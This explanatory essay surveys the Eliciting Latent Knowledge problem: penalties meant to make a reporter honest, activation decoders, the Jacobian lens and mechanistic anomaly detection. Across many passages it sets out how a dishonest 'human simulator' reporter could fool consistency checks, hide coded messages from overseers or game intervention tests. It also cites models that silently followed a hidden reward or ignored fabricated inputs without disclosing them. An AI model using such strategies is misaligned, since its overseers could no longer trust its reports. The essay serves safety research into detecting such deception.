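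Even this wouldn't guarantee honest answers about the diamond. A reporter could learn to translate the ball's path, because that saves time, and still simulate a viewer whenever someone asks about theft. And if the predictor has already computed what a guard watching the screen believes, the reporter can look up his belief as quickly as the fact, so a time penalty doesn't favor the fact. The penalty is therefore stronger against a simulator that models people on its own than against one that reuses the predictor's work. ARC assumes the reverse order of difficulty.

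At this stage, Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that isn't fully honest. If translation merely helped with the training task, the reporter with the lowest loss would have to contain a translator, even if it didn't always use the translator's output. They think the hardest part is finding any training task for which direct translation is part of the best solution.

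## Penalties on how the reporter works

Penalties on a reporter's size and running time can both favour the human simulator once the predictor is large enough. Because an honest translator may be long and slow, other proposals use different features to identify the simulator. One is that the simulator needs the predicted footage before it can work out what a viewer would believe. Another is that it would work just as well with any other predictor that produced the same footage.

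### Waiting for the footage

Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation behind the activations it reads. The predictor computes the predicted footage last, so a reporter that reads it is also penalized for the computation that produced it. If the reporter's own computation weren't penalized, it could read only the inputs and repeat the predictor's work without penalty. Their pseudocode gives the reporter only the early footage, the planned actions and the random numbers that the predictor draws, so the reporter has to recompute anything else it uses.

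Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events minute by minute. A robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at minute 20, and the screen rips at minute 55. Once the predictor reaches minute 20, the translator can answer that the diamond is gone. The simulator has to continue to minute 60 to have everything a viewer would see.

The counterexample is a robber who, at minute 5, rigs the camera to show a safe diamond whatever happens. He will take the diamond at minute 20 only if he can do so undetected. The predictor hasn't yet computed at minute 5 whether he will take it, but it can already infer that no viewer will believe the diamond is gone. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will stay or that viewers will believe so. It answers "safe" at minute 5, while the translator has to wait until minute 20.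 Training will favour this shortcut if it ever saves time on a labelled scene without causing a mistake, for example when somebody rigs the camera and then leaves the diamond alone.

Such a reporter still translates in many scenes, so it contains much of what the owner wants. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible, though less than 50 percent likely, that better penalties could force a typical dishonest reporter to contain a translator. If people knew all the shortcuts, they could train a translator to score well in combination with them and then remove the shortcuts, but people generally won't know them. Imitative generalization might find the shortcuts in a form people can use, but that could take more computation than letting a network learn them directly.

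Several entries in the 2022 contest run by the Alignment Research Center restricted the reporter's inputs more directly. One version penalizes a reporter for each activation it reads but lets it choose different ones for every scene. It fails for the same reason as the penalty on late variables, because determining what viewers will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than determining what is true. Another version fixes in advance which activations the reporter can read for each question. But a predictor might store its conclusions as a list in the order it reached them, and then nobody could say beforehand where a fact about the diamond would be.

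A third group of entries proposes training many reporters, each on a random subset of activations, so that some subsets might allow translation but not simulation. This works badly if the simulator needs far fewer activations than the translator. Suppose the translator needs all of n particular activations and the simulator needs k others, with k much smaller than n. If each activation is included with probability p, the chance that a subset allows translation but not simulation is pⁿ(1 − pᵏ), which is at most about k/(2.7n). With k = 1,000 and n = 10⁹, that bound is about one subset in 2.7 million.

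The developers could instead compress the latent state so that it still answers a list of questions but no longer lets another model reconstruct the footage. This fails if the compressor runs the human simulator itself and stores only what a viewer would conclude about those questions. That code can take fewer bits than any code that supports translation, because it discards whatever means nothing to people. But the simplest way to find it is to search every possible world, which would take far too long. The Alignment Research Center says a quick approximation exists in some settings, and that relying on one here is a further pessimistic assumption. In practice, it expects the best compressor to translate in some places and simulate in others.

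### Working with too many predictors

A translator depends on the details of one predictor. To report a diamond, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would give nonsense in a predictor where those nodes represent something else. A simulator depends only on the nodes that hold the footage. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works well with. A reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted footage.

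The justification is that a translator's description can serve two purposes. For someone who already knows the human model, a description of how the two models correspond also reveals a lot about the predictor. Describing the predictor and the translator together may then take less space than describing the predictor and the simulator. Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the pseudocode starts from the real one and searches for a simpler one that still fits the reporter's answers. Roughly, the penalty is

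complexity of the reporter + complexity of the real predictor − complexity of the simplest predictor that fits

Suppose the translator has a complexity of 300 units and the simulator 100, and that the simplest predictors that fit them have 380 and 100 units. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| Reporter | Penalty if the real predictor has 1,000 units | Penalty if it has 50 units |
|---|---|---|
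| Direct translator | 300 + 1,000 − 380 = 920 | at least 300 |
| Human simulator | 100 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,000 | at most 150 |
| Simulator that checks the predictor | 1,100 + 1,000 − 1,000 = 1,100 | 150 |

The last row is Christiano and colleagues' counterexample. This reporter stores a copy of the predictor it expects, makes a few spot checks, and answers nonsense if anything differs. It therefore fits exactly one predictor and takes hardly any extra time. It loses when the predictor is complex, because it has to store the copy, but it wins when the predictor has a short description. A predictor with an enormous number of nodes can still have a short description, as in a model of physics where every atom follows the same few laws.

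In this calculation the spot checks don't help, because the copy adds as much complexity as it saves elsewhere. A simple predictor is enough to defeat the penalty. The checks would help if the number of predictors carried more weight than the reporter's complexity, but Christiano and colleagues say that the two must carry equal weight.

A defender could reply that no good predictor is that simple, because it must also store starting conditions, including everything it knows about people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this helps, though they don't consider the question completely settled. The simulator describes the people in the predictor's world as well as the translator does, so the translator would have to make up the difference in describing the rest of that world.

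### Answers that do not fit together

A simulator gives the most convincing answer about each scene separately, so its answers need not agree. Suppose two scenes have almost the same actions and footage, but a viewer could notice tampering in only one. If the reporter describes tampering only in that scene, a person who compares the two has reason to be suspicious.

Christiano and colleagues also give a statistical version. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops him. Across some set of plans, the vault stops him 1 percent of the time and tampers with the camera 1 percent of the time, so the diamond looks safe in about 2 percent of cases. Some plans have a property X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory, which corrupts nearby locations and is a first step towards corrupting the camera. People can see X but don't know what it does, so when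 X is present they still give tampering a probability of 1 percent, while the predictor gives it 49 percent. The predictor therefore assigns a 50 percent probability to the diamond looking safe in these cases, compared with people's 2 percent.

The simulator combines the predictor's footage with a viewer's explanation of it. A viewer who sees a safe-looking diamond considers tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the simulator reports each with a probability of 50% × 50% = 25%. Since either event alone would explain the footage, the viewer assigns only a 0.5% probability to both having happened.

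| Reporter | Tampering | Diamond safe | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | about 0.25% | about 6% |
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |

Christiano and colleagues give 0.5 percent as the simulator's probability that both events happen. This matches the viewer's figure before multiplying by the 50 percent chance that the diamond looks safe, which would bring it to 0.25 percent. Both numbers are far below 6 percent. The simulator makes each event seem to lower the chance of the other, although nothing in the world connects them.

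The direction of the error depends on which way people are wrong. If the predictor gave the diamond only a 1 percent chance of looking safe, the simulator would report 0.5 percent for each event and 0.005 percent for both, which is twice the figure for independent events. The training procedure would therefore sample many scenes and tally the reporter's answers about X, tampering, safety and appearance. It could use the tally to determine whether people expect the diamond to look safe too often or too rarely, and penalize the correlation that a simulator would then produce. This would work even if the real events were not independent. In the example, the simulator's correlation is more negative than the translator's whatever the translator reports.

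A dishonest reporter would have trouble evading such checks because it sees one scene at a time and doesn't know which others a check will include. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory. A weak verifier can establish many more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one, because the two must give consistent answers without knowing what the other was asked.

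But the reporter could correct its own correlations. It would start from the simulator's answers, search for cases where they produce a suspicious pattern, and shift the probabilities without changing the predicted footage. In the example, it could report probabilities of about 29.3 percent for tampering, 29.3 percent for a safe diamond and 8.6 percent for both. The two events are then independent, and the diamond still looks safe in 29.3 + 29.3 − 8.6 = 50 percent of cases. These answers pass the check even though the diamond is actually safe in only 1 percent of cases.

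Nearly all of this work depends on the human model, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. The exception is finding out which way people are wrong about X. Running the predictor on many scenes with X would show this but take a lot of computation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could use an intermediate model instead. Suppose the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹²N, and that a model's running time is proportional to its size. A million runs of the intermediate model would then take 1/500,000 as long as one run of the predictor.

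The intermediate model would have to be good enough to expose the error about X. Nothing guarantees that a model twice the size of the human one would be, but the counterexample needs only a possible world in which it is good enough. Christiano and colleagues say their argument is very far from watertight, and that some consistency check may well give translation a large advantage. They suspect a dishonest strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They are more hopeful about examining why answers are consistent.

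A related proposal from the contest, based on continuity, was to penalize a reporter during training for giving very different answers when two latent states are very close. With the screen that goes up faster each time, for instance, the simulator's answer changes abruptly between two nearly identical thefts. But the predictor might store its conclusions as sentences. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault" differ by one word, so the translator would be highly discontinuous and the simulator could easily be smoother. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation doesn't solve this, because the world itself has sharp transitions. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can send it somewhere completely different a few seconds later. The Alignment Research Center had not found a definition of continuity that avoids these problems.

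### Matching how the two worlds behave

Consistency can also apply over time. If the AI's model and the human's both describe the same world, then translating a state and then letting it evolve should give the same result as letting it evolve first and then translating it. A decade before the ELK report, de Blanc (2011) built a method on this idea in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He asked what an agent should do when it adopts a new model of the world but its goal refers to the old one.

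He considers models with finitely many hidden states. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model has the subscript 0 and the new one 1. A map φ sends each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, which is the job of the correspondence map c. A second map, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse, goes the other way. The method searches for maps that make these approximations as close as possible:

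T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ and A₁ ≈ A₀φ

along with the same two conditions in the opposite direction. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected number of extra bits that a distribution costs someone who uses it in place of the true one.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and aims to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best result of ten searches mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner ones, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right end. He calls the method ad hoc and says that it isn't practical for large models.

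The method needs no labels, but it fails when someone tampers with the sensors. Christiano and colleagues object that if tampering makes the world look to people like some other state, the best match is that other state. Suppose people believe that a fake feed has a 10 percent chance of looking fake at each step, but a perfect fake never does. Translating the perfect fake as "fake feed" carries a penalty of log₂(1/0.9), about 0.15 bits, at every step. Translating it as "the diamond is safe" carries no penalty if people expect a safe diamond always to look safe. Christiano and colleagues add that de Blanc didn't claim a solution for the worst case, so the problem probably didn't surprise him.

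### Being useful to a second AI

A translator's answers contain information from the latent state that a simulator's answers leave out. Rewarding answers just for varying with the latent state doesn't work, because a simulator can use the state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage. The most common idea in the contest was therefore to train a second AI on a task using the reporter's answers, usually guessing the predictor's activations, and to reward the reporter when the second AI does well.

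The two AIs could develop a code. The reporter could send coded messages by varying its wording without changing the meaning, or by giving arbitrary answers to questions that people can't judge. If the true answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" 90 percent of the time, it carries only about 0.47 bits on average. So 100 independent true answers of this kind carry about 47 bits, while 100 coded answers can carry 100 bits. The Alignment Research Center considers these channels practically always available and gave only an honourable mention to entries that could be defeated by them.

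Better entries removed variation in wording and required the answers to be consistent with one another. A reporter can then send a message only by choosing which of the possible worlds that fit the footage to describe. For instance, it could encode the message in what it reports about the far side of the moon, or in whether it reports tampering at all. Encoding messages this way efficiently may be impossible. The Center considers it substantively more pessimistic to assume that it is possible, and it gave these entries prizes.

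Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic built something similar with real language models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They trained two models together, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. The reward depends mainly on how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original.

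That reward alone did not keep the descriptions readable. In some early runs they turned into garbled text while the reconstruction improved, as someone worried about codes would expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then started by training both models on ordinary summaries, and found little evidence of a code afterwards. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. The researchers think a code would probably emerge with enough optimization.

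But descriptions without a code can still be false. The descriptions contained false claims about the text the model had read, at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the rebuilding model from one released pair as a judge. It ranked the original description above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but above a version with one false claim in only 60.2 percent of 35 cases. The standard error is 6.7 points, so the true rate could be close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. This matters for the vault because an honest and a dishonest account of a quiet night might differ only in the claim that the diamond is gone.

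More training on the same reward doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that descriptions became worse at revealing when a book was written after the first 100 rounds of training, although the reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that this information may contribute too little to the reconstruction. A short final phase that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones made the checkable claims much more accurate. Claims about tampering that nobody can detect could not be checked this way.

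The same technique is relevant to the penalty for working with many predictors. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reused these systems on lightly modified versions of the original model without retraining. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest model. A reporter that reads internal variables may therefore also work with many predictors similar to its own, and the penalty would have to test it on less similar ones to distinguish it from a simulator.

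The second AI could also do some of the predictor's work. In one type of entry, the predictor translates its state into human terms, passes the translation to a model of human reasoning, and uses the result in its forecast. An honest translation would make the model's help useful, but a fictional one might too. For example, the predictor could describe a made-up room in which a computer is running a calculation the predictor needs, and the model of human reasoning would do the calculation to work out what happens next.

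### Changing an answer and rerunning the predictor

Another prize-winning idea tests a reporter by intervening on the predictor. The procedure finds the smallest change to the latent state that flips the reporter's answer to a question, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. It then recomputes everything that depends on the changed variables, and a person judges whether the reporter's answers to further questions make sense together. A translator's answer depends on the variables for the diamond, so changing them should also change the forecast footage and the later answers.

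This works best when each answer depends on a few fixed variables, which the predictor may not provide. If it doesn't, a dishonest reporter can monitor a small part of the latent state that normally never changes. While that part is unchanged, the reporter simulates a viewer. If it changes, the reporter reads the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond were gone", and simulates a person reasoning about that hypothetical. Writing the code takes a smaller change than moving the diamond in the predictor's model, so the procedure will select the code, and the answers will be perfectly consistent.

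In a related experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of one activation, rebuilt vectors from the old and new texts, and added the average difference between them to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is good evidence that the word "reward" in the descriptions corresponded to something the model was using. But the counterexample concerns a reporter trained to pass the test, and nobody had trained these descriptions to pass it.

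### Training one reporter after another

The last idea is to penalize changes to the reporter instead of its complexity. Developers would train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the one before, and a reporter for each. The first predictor might be simple enough that a complexity penalty selects an honest translator. After that, developers would penalize only the difference between one reporter and the next. Switching to a simulator always adds a certain amount of complexity, so if the steps are small enough, updating the translator should incur a smaller penalty than switching.

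According to the Alignment Research Center, this can fail if the predictor acquires an entirely new way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, a predictor that forecasts using gliders might also begin to simulate individual cells and average the two forecasts. The new method can start with almost no weight, so the predictor changes smoothly. But its translator needs a complete dictionary for cells as soon as the new method has any weight. If that dictionary takes 10¹⁰ bits and a simulator of a viewer takes 10⁹, the penalty favours adding the simulator. The resulting reporter would translate what the predictor computes with gliders and simulate a viewer for what it computes with cells.

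The predictor might avoid the jump by learning its own translation between gliders and cells, which the reporter could reuse. To keep the counterexample, the Center assumes that using the same bits for the new method would improve the predictor's forecasts more. It calls this an easy assumption to add, since the counterexample already assumes that translation is more complex than either forecasting method.

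Since the penalties fail in different cases, Christiano and colleagues would in practice train many reporters under different combinations of them and distrust a plan if any reporter described tampering. Only one reporter would then need to detect the tampering, but the method would stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. Requiring the reporters to agree would be worse, because if the penalties favour simulators, that requirement will favour them too.

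## Decoders that put a network's activations into words

ARC's reporter was a theoretical design, but researchers now train language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in plain language. These decoders resemble ARC's reporter, except that the predictor they read is a language model rather than a model of a building. They can't settle the worst-case argument, but they give some idea of how hard translation is for existing networks and of what a decoder learns when people can check all of its training answers.

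### How a decoder gets its training answers

Pan and colleagues introduced the approach in 2024 under the name LatentQA. A target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activations. A second model, usually a copy of the target, receives those activations together with a question and is trained to answer it correctly.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built a more general version. The decoder's prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each recorded vector. After the decoder's second layer, they add the recorded vector v to the decoder's own activation h at that placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

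h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The decoder's remaining layers then process the result as they would any other input.

The correct answers come from the text that the target was reading. In LatentQA, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model writes an instruction that gives the target an attribute, and writes questions and answers about that attribute. If the instruction is to talk like a pirate, the decoder has to infer this from the activations. Karvonen and colleagues added yes-or-no questions from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a statement is true. They also added a task that needs no labels, in which the decoder receives the activations for a stretch of text and predicts up to 20 tokens before or after it.

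The full mixture has about a million examples. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a target model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion, and it changed only a small set of adapter weights. So if the translator really does translate, it adds little to the model it reads.

Most of these labels concern things that a person could have found by reading the text, so the decoder is like a SmartVault reporter trained on scenes that viewers can follow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this the central weakness of supervised decoders. Researchers can train these decoders only where they can establish what the activations encode, and must rely on generalization elsewhere.

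### Reading the activations or recovering the text

Suppose a target model processes a sentence about the United States, and the decoder correctly identifies the country's currency as the dollar. The decoder may have found the target's knowledge of currencies in the activations, or it may have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the currency from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran a series of controls to distinguish these two possibilities.

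They first gave the decoder's base model the original text and the question, without the activations. On six kinds of factual question, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 percent correctly this way, the same as the average for a LatentQA decoder that had the activations. Ministral 8B answered 68 percent correctly from the text alone, compared with 61 percent for the decoder with activations.

This comparison could seem unfair because the decoder never sees the text, so Li and colleagues trained a separate network on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the text from the activations. They gave its imperfect reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which again averaged about 64 percent. The activations evidently contain enough of the text for a decoder to do well without learning anything about how the target processed it.

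This is nearly the human simulator's procedure, with recovered text in place of footage. Its answers differ from a faithful translation's only when the decoder and the target model have learned different things, so Li and colleagues created such cases. They fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, each with a home country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They didn't train the decoder on these biographies, and the text they gave the target didn't state the answers.

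The table shows average accuracy over the six attributes when the target was a version of Llama.

| What the target learned | Base model with the text only | Decoder with the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes that suit the person's name | 15% | 33% |
| The same attributes, shuffled among people | 1% | about 4% |
| Invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The decoder did fairly well only when stereotypes based on the name were often right. When it read the target trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned. Like a human simulator, it gave the answers a person would expect, in this case from the name.

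Another possible explanation for these failures is that the target had not yet retrieved the person's favourite food when the researchers recorded its activations, which would have left nothing to translate. Probes also did poorly in a related test, with accuracies of 18 to 38 percent.

The last control avoids this problem by reversing the roles. Li and colleagues taught the invented biographies to the decoder and used a target that knew nothing about them. A faithful decoder should then score zero, but this one named the attributes from its own training 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these hits may be lucky guesses from a short list of options, but the list also came from the decoder's own training.

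### Secrets that the decoder could not have guessed

Karvonen and colleagues responded to this worry with tests in which recovering the text wouldn't help. One test used 20 models trained to play a game like Taboo, each giving hints towards a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word isn't in the prompt, and the decoder was trained only on activations from the original model, so it couldn't have learned in training which word was secret. It named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

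In a second test, the target follows a hidden instruction written in an encoded form. The decoder recovered the instruction 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier internal method. Simple methods that use only the target's outputs remained competitive, though the decoder matched or beat them on two of three secret-keeping tasks. The best of these methods made the target finish a user's sentence beginning "The secret is".

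Karvonen and colleagues also made their own version of the shuffled biographies. Decoding accuracy for the open models rose from about 5 percent without decoder training to about 14 percent with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35 percent, but the choice of mixture made no clear difference. The target models themselves answered over 80 percent of open-ended questions about these facts correctly, but did little better than chance when the same facts were put as yes-or-no questions.

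Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that decoders extract some facts they couldn't have inferred from the text, but also fill gaps with plausible answers of their own. A reader can't tell from a single answer which has happened. The secrets were also ordinary words, which the decoder's base model had already learned. The attributes Li and colleagues invented are a slightly better stand-in for an alien concept, and the decoder scored zero on them until someone taught it the words.

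### Attempts to make decoders more reliable

A decoder that is often wrong could still be useful if it indicated which answers were unreliable. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested five ways of estimating confidence on four decoders that had to name secret words. Asking the decoder to state its confidence as a number was useless on all four. Scoring each candidate from a list of possible answers worked best. When no list was available, drawing twenty answers and checking how often they agreed gave the best-calibrated estimate, after tuning on five words the researchers already knew.

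A question about the diamond has only two possible answers, so listing them is easy. Tuning is harder because it would require examples of thefts the owner already knows about. Checking whether repeated answers agree also can't expose a human simulator, because it would give the same wrong answer all twenty times.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make decoders less vague and less prone to inventing details. They trained the decoders on text the target network had generated, improved the conversational data, supplied activations from more layers and changed the formula for adding them. They report that the decoders became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

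Other designs change where the training signal comes from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) trains an encoder to compress the target's activations into a few active concepts, and a decoder to predict the upcoming text from those concepts. Any web page can serve as training data, without labels for what the activations mean. But the training favors concepts that help predict what comes next, so an encoder trained this way on the vault's footage could represent a perfect fake and a real diamond the same way, as the thrifty predictor does.

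Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders use one model to describe an activation vector in words and a second to rebuild the vector from that description. Training rewards any information that helps the reconstruction, whether or not it affects the next words. After the two models were trained together, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations, up from 30 to 40 percent. The descriptions sometimes led to discoveries the researchers could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had classified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found prompts translated into English whose replies were still in the original language.

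The false claims in these descriptions usually fit the theme of the text. A description of a passage about a dynasty, for example, might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. That is a sensible way to find leads. But the vault's owner needs to know one specific fact, whether the diamond is safe, and a false report that it is safe would also fit the theme.

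*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) requires the decoder to write down what an activation contains before anyone asks a question about it. The decoder then has less room to tailor an answer to a question, but it can still invent content.

### The part of the computation that is close to words

All these methods add a second model, which brings its own beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoided this by asking which words an activation makes the target itself more likely to say. They measured how a small change in the activations at one layer would alter the model's final activations, at that point in the text or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J for each layer, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary:

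scores = W × norm(J × h)

Here h is the activation, norm rescales the vector, and W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token. Averaging over many prompts picks out what the model is generally disposed to say when it has this activation, even if it doesn't say it in the current text. The method, called the Jacobian lens, assigns each token a direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" to mean the activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions, typically up to 25.

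They intervened on this part of the model's activations to test whether the model uses it. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the intended answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

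To check whether any representation of a spider would have worked as well, they built representations of the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They then split each representation into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15 percent of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for the remainder. When they exchanged the remainder but held the J-space part at its original value, the figure fell to 6 percent. So most of the remainder's effect came from later layers converting it into the verbal form.

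For whole activations, the J-space explains at most 10 percent of the variance beyond what random directions would. Variance measures the size of the numbers, not how many facts they encode, so this doesn't mean that 90 percent of the model's knowledge can't be put into words. But a lot of useful computation does take place outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced Spanish with French in the J-space while a model was working on a Spanish passage, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

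In another experiment, the model continued a text whose lines all had about the same length. It broke the lines in the right places, so it must have kept track of the length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in the J-space changed that answer to 65, but the same replacement had no effect on the line breaks.

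That result is encouraging for translation, because it shows a model putting a silently used quantity into words on request. However, line lengths and languages already have human names. A concept with no word for it would also lie outside the J-space, and the lens could not name it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the features outside the J-space, as far as they could interpret them, are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. They report that some readouts made no sense to them, and that the lens shows almost nothing in the first third of the layers, possibly because it doesn't work well there. They warn that a misaligned behaviour could become practised enough to run without entering the J-space.

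One of their cases is close to the SmartVault. A safety tester gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, and the model replied without using them or mentioning that anything was wrong. While the model was reading the results, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The lens is a single fixed matrix, but it was enough to reveal that the model had registered that its input was false.

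### What training on human text makes easier

A translator for current language models can be small and use little compute, at least for facts that people have words for. This is a reason not to expect an enormous correspondence map in these systems, though the translators are still unreliable. Several features of language models make them easier to translate than the vault's predictor would be.

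A decoder for a language model can start as a copy of that model, so it already uses the same internal variables and can put them into sentences. When Li and colleagues trained a Ministral decoder to read Llama's activations, it averaged about 8 percent accuracy on six kinds of factual question, compared with over 60 percent for a Llama decoder. Better methods may well narrow that gap, since researchers have matched the vector spaces of different text models. But a predictor trained only on camera footage can't describe anything in words, so a copy of it would have to learn language before it could serve as a decoder.

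Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a language model may keep its intermediate results close to words because words are all it can produce. They predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. If they are right, the most accessible variables in a model that predicts camera footage might describe what the camera is about to show, which are the variables a human simulator needs.

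A model also learns from text what people tend to believe, which makes the human simulator easier to learn too. The shuffled biographies show this effect on a small scale, because the decoder falls back on what a name suggests. Researchers could detect this because they had written the biographies and knew each person's favourite food.

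## Detecting tampering without translating

A decoder has to put the predictor's variables into words, which is hard if they match no human concept. But the SmartVault's owner could reject a dangerous plan without learning what happens in the vault, as long as they knew that the predicted footage looks good for an unusual reason.

The idea grew out of ARC's consistency checks. A clever simulator can pass them by adjusting its answers until they agree, whereas a translator's answers agree because they describe one world. Christiano and colleagues suggested using these "reasons for consistency" to tell the two apart. They expected to run into long-studied philosophical problems, but thought that having two specific reporters to distinguish gave them a new way to approach those problems.

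In November 2022, Christiano proposed a version of the idea without the reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes his joint work with Mark Xu on finding the reasons behind the predictor's own forecasts.

### The usual reason for a safe-looking diamond

The method starts with trusted scenes, in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault because it really does. The predictor's forecasts for these scenes follow a specific pattern in which millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it hardly changes over time. The developers look for an explanation of how the predictor's weights produce this pattern. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for that forecast, and reject the plan if it doesn't.

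One of Christiano's examples uses the Game of Life. Two sensors at positions (25, 25) and (75, 75) report whether their cells are alive. In the training data, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from the first to the second. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. The usual explanation for that timing fails because the glider at the second sensor never passed the first. A detector could detect that failure without having a concept of a glider.

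Suppose the SmartVault's predictor tracks atoms and light. In the trusted scenes, the image stays the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image still doesn't change, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. Even an atom-for-atom replica would be an anomaly. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here someone replaced them all with identical ones.

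Nobody had to specify which atoms make up a diamond. The developers use the trusted scenes to identify the relevant part of the predictor's computation, and then only need to know whether that part is responsible again. They no longer need the correspondence map c.

An ordinary anomaly detector looks for unusual inputs, whereas this one looks for unusual processing. Let f(x) measure how safe the diamond looks in the forecast for scene x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted scenes. For a new scene x*, the detector has to determine how much of the difference

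f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that make f vary in the trusted scenes. A strange scene can pass if the predictor handles it in the normal way, and a scene that looks ordinary can fail.

This requires a definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't have. It hoped to formalize heuristic arguments, which start from reasonable default assumptions and can be revised when someone finds a better argument. For example, we can estimate that half of all numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors by assuming that even and odd are equally common. ARC didn't ask for proofs because nobody could expect to prove that a large network's weights make objects persist in its model of the world. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu discussed the hope that a theory of heuristic arguments would define a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

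The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* lists two further tasks: finding sufficiently specific explanations and checking whether an explanation applies to a particular case. It describes the first as the main technical risk, because there is no simple intuitive story for why finding such explanations should be feasible.

### Which reasons to trust

A real predictor may have thousands of mechanisms that lead it to forecast a safe-looking diamond. Tampering may be among them even if it never happened in the trusted scenes, because the predictor may have assigned it some probability there. The developers therefore can't approve every mechanism in the explanation, and they may not know which ones are bad.

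Christiano proposes a conservative rule. The developers choose a small number ε that exceeds the total share of bad reasons in the trusted data. If the reasons have probabilities p₁ to p_N, any set S of them might be the complete set of good ones as long as

sum of p over S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

A new plan passes only if every such set accounts for its forecast. The made-up shares below show how the choice of ε matters.

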